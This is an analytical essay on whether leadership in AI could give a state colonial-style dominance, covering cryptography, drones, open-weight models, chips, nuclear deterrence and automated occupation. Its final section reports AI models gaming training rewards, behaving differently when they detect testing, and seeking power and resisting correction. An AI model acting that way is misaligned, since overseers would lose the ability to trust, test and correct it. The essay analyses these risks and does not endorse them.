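AI has also found weaknesses in encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found flaws in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, did not name any algorithm and said the public faced no immediate threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that US agencies described the danger inconsistently on 2 December.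 The National Security Agency called it "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but said in a joint statement with two other agencies that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

These flaws could be very valuable if they let someone read a rival's messages. In the First World War, British codebreakers read a German telegram offering Mexico an alliance, and its publication helped bring the United States into the war. Anyone who had stored old encrypted messages might also be able to read them.

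Such an advantage would be hard to keep. Two companies found the weaknesses independently, and they warn in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs." Newer encryption standards use different mathematics and don't have these flaws, so a rival can protect its future messages by switching. Secret flaws are also awkward to use as threats, because a government that reveals what it can do gives its target a reason to fix the problem. They are more useful for spying or surprise attack than for making another country obey.

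### Cheap drones and expensive defenses

Scharre thinks drones and AI are narrowing the gap between the United States and weaker opponents. In 39 days of war, American forces made more than 13,000 strikes on Iran. Iran fired over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. Its attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, and seven American service members died. When Scharre wrote in June, the Iranian government was still in power and had a grip on the Strait of Hormuz.

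Cost was part of the problem. Scharre gives two estimates for an Iranian Shahed drone, $35,000 and $7,000. Using one interceptor for each drone, the defender spends this much for every dollar the attacker spends:

| Interceptor | Price | Against a $35,000 drone | Against a $7,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4,000,000 | $114 | $571 |
| Coyote | $125,000 | $3.57 | $17.86 |
| Merops | $15,000 | $0.43 | $2.14 |

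The cheaper interceptors could remove much of Iran's cost advantage if American factories made enough of them. A defender also has to consider the value of what it protects, since a $7,000 drone can destroy an aircraft worth millions.

The United States has a large enough economy to fight a drone war but has not yet built enough drones. Its GDP is 140 times Ukraine's, but Ukraine makes about four million drones a year while the US Army is buying 50,000. The US military tends to buy small numbers of expensive weapons, and a Chinese company, DJI, dominates the market for the small civilian drones that many military drones are based on. Ukraine also has a much stronger reason to hurry because it is fighting for its survival. The American shortage may not last, since the Pentagon fielded 10,000 armored vehicles in about eighteen months after making them a priority in 2007.

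Iran is also mixed evidence for Scharre's argument. Its drones raised the cost of the war but could not stop American aircraft from bombing the country. The United States won control of the air but did not achieve its aims, which is evidence of the limits of bombing as much as of the effectiveness of drones.

Scharre's comparison with other recent wars is more persuasive. He cites Stephen Biddle's finding that in land wars between 1956 and 1992, the two sides' military technology was on average less than three years apart. By contrast, at Amoafo in 1874, British soldiers with breech-loaders fought Asante soldiers with flintlocks, a type of gun about a century and a half older. A leader in AI might reopen a gap of that kind, for example with swarms of thousands of self-coordinating drones, but only if its rivals could not soon build similar swarms.

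### What rivals can copy

Anyone can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the numbers that determine how it works. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka takes such a model's score on a set of tests and finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

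Other tests show open models further behind. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks the gap with its own index of AI ability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* tracks it for hacking. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on tests with public questions to results on tests with private ones, which developers cannot easily prepare their models for.

| Test | How far open-weight models trail |
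|---|---|
| Progress index used by Raschka, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's general index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Public tests | 4–6 months |
| Private tests | 8–10 months |

The private tests are probably the better guide to general ability, so three months is likely too short an estimate of the lag. The companies' unreleased models may be further ahead still. Even a short delay can matter when progress is fast. In the British tests, models progressed from a weakly defended network to a much harder one in eight months, so an open model that trailed by six or seven months would miss most of that improvement.

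But a model can be useful for attack without being the best. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report on GLM 5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model used published fixes for the Firefox browser to find the flaws and build working attacks before users had received the updates.

Companies can also copy a closed model's abilities by training their own models on its answers (distillation). Scharre argues that Chinese companies have largely canceled the American lead in models this way. But he thinks the United States could stretch a three-month lead to 18 months by restricting releases, which would give its armed forces more time to learn to use the technology.

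Computing hardware is harder to copy. According to CFR, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing cluster performance in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. At that ratio, the United States could run about five times as many copies of the same model as China. Scharre compares computing power to manufacturing capacity in the industrial age. CFR adds that self-improving AI could widen the gap so far that smaller powers would never catch up.

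Successive US administrations tightened controls on chip exports to China for years, but in January 2026 the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip. No H200s had arrived in China under that approval by April. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad without importing chips, and in November the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on this kind of remote access.

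Chip controls have a better chance of working than the Brussels Act's ban on selling modern rifles to Africans had, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines for producing them, while dozens of firms made rifles and France left a large gap in the ban at Djibouti. But China is making progress with older chipmaking equipment. Rivals may also make better use of what they have. Britain was the first to develop aircraft carriers, but it put the air force in charge of naval aviation instead of the navy, and by the Second World War it had fallen behind Japan and the United States.

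### Nuclear deterrence

No country that Europeans conquered in the nineteenth century could destroy London or Paris in return. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and a leader in AI could not safely invade one of them unless it could first disable almost all of that state's weapons.

The required success rate is extremely high. Suppose that a country has 100 missile launchers, and that an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one before it fires. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying them all is:

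0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If a state with an AI lead had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of a rival's 100 nuclear launchers, and those chances were independent, at least one launcher would survive about 63 percent of the time, and each could carry several warheads. If the chance for each launcher were 95 percent, the probability of destroying all of them would be less than 1 percent. But the chances may not be independent, since a way to track every submarine or disrupt the command network could make many launchers vulnerable or unusable at once.

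Some analysts fear that AI will enable a country to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) review the arguments in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. AI might find submarines and mobile launchers, or help build an impenetrable missile defense. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat these methods, and that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome the countermeasures. AI could also help a country hide its weapons.

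Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh compare a superintelligence's powers to those people have ascribed to gods, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that humans may be no better able to predict its methods than gorillas are to predict ours. These comparisons are a reason for uncertainty, but they do not show that a reliable method of disarmament exists. Fearon's position is stronger for the near future, because an attacker could hardly test a complete disarming strike in advance and would risk its own cities if the strike failed.

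Nuclear deterrence could fail even if no country can carry out a perfect first strike. Governments cannot measure a rival's AI as easily as they can count its missiles, so both sides in a crisis might expect to win. A government that feared losing its weapons might fire early or let a machine decide when to launch. The Soviet Union built a system known as "Dead Hand" to automate part of that decision.

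A country might also attack a rival's data centers before the rival got too far ahead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would start such a war now, because each has nuclear weapons and few leaders take superintelligence seriously. They think the danger would rise if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. Taiwan adds to the risk because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island.

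Nuclear weapons do not protect against every kind of dominance. Few governments would risk nuclear war because a rival's economy was growing faster, so nuclear weapons would not block the peaceful route in Davidson's model. Most countries have no nuclear weapons of their own, and Iran had none when the United States bombed it. A leader in AI could therefore gain coercive power over much of the world without being able to conquer China, Russia or the United States.

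### Robots in place of soldiers and officials

Colonial governments depended on local soldiers and officials because Europeans were too few and too expensive. Occupying a country still takes many people. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual cites a common minimum of 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants. For a population of 90 million, roughly that of Iran, that means 1.8 million people, more than the entire American active-duty military.

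Machines that did this work would change the economics of empire. Gartzke and Rohner argue that ruling a territory stops being profitable when soldiers and officials cost more than the territory is worth. If one person could supervise ten machines, each as useful as a human soldier, the same occupation would need about 180,000 people.

Robots are improving but are not yet close to this. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, found that progress on physical tasks lagged behind progress on mental ones, and that people were often remotely controlling the robots in impressive demonstrations.

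A robot searching houses would face much less predictable situations than one on a production line, where an occasional failure may be tolerable. One mistake during a search could kill a family and turn a neighborhood against the occupier.

Drones are more developed than humanoids, but they are more useful for killing people than for governing them. Scharre reports that they cause most Russian casualties in Ukraine. Most still have a human pilot, though some can steer themselves for the last few hundred meters to a target if jamming breaks the connection. Drones can make a road too dangerous to use, but an occupier also has to settle disputes, guard buildings and make arrests.

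AI agents could replace officials sooner than robots could replace soldiers. Agents can translate, keep tax records and search phone data or satellite images for signs of resistance. An occupier with these tools would depend less on local clerks and informers. But people under occupation can give false information or stop using phones, and someone still has to enforce the orders they ignore. An army of robots could also have too little contact with local people, a weakness Lyall and Wilson saw in mechanized armies.

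A government that replaced soldiers with AI would have less to fear from mutiny, but it might have to rely on engineers and companies that could refuse to help. CFR describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 over using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk while the company's Claude model was supporting operations in Iran.

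### Whether the leader would control its own AI

If machines could do all this work, rule might last longer than colonial rule did. Machines would not tire of a war or vote against it, and an automated police force might not need the cooperation of the people it watched. The AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner has warned that superintelligence could make dictatorship permanent. This assumes the machines would keep obeying whoever deployed them.

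Rendall and colleagues call the danger of an AI race a triple risk because a country that enters it could lose to its rival, start a war or lose control of its own AI. The last risk has no real counterpart in earlier arms races, because battleships and rifles could fail but could not pursue goals of their own.

Loss of control could begin in training. Developers often reward behavior they can measure as a stand-in for what they want, and a model may learn to get the reward in ways they did not intend. Many different goals can also lead to the same good behavior in training, so developers may not discover which one a model has learned until its circumstances change. Testing only partly solves this problem, because leading models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently.

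An AI could achieve almost any goal more easily if it had more resources and was not switched off. Rendall and colleagues therefore worry that a very capable AI with the wrong goals would seek power and resist correction, even if it was not hostile to people. They accept that experts disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, but they were judging systems that nobody has built yet.

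Racing makes the problem worse by leaving less time for safety research and discouraging rivals from working on it together. If two countries each accepted a 10 percent risk of losing control, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is:

1 − 0.9² = 19%

Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion from the same danger and wanted the United States to build a large lead, then use part of it to work on safety. That could work if the lead were secure and the government chose to slow down. Rendall and colleagues doubt both assumptions, since China might start a preventive war before the United States got that far ahead, and the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligent AI would have the right goals. They also think China does not yet appear to be racing for superintelligence, so an American race might push it to start.

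The nearest colonial parallel is the Bengal Army's mutiny in 1857. Britain recovered partly because most of its other Indian forces, which had different recruits and grievances, stayed loyal. A government that ran its army and administration on copies of a single AI model might have no loyal forces to fall back on, because every copy could share the same fault.
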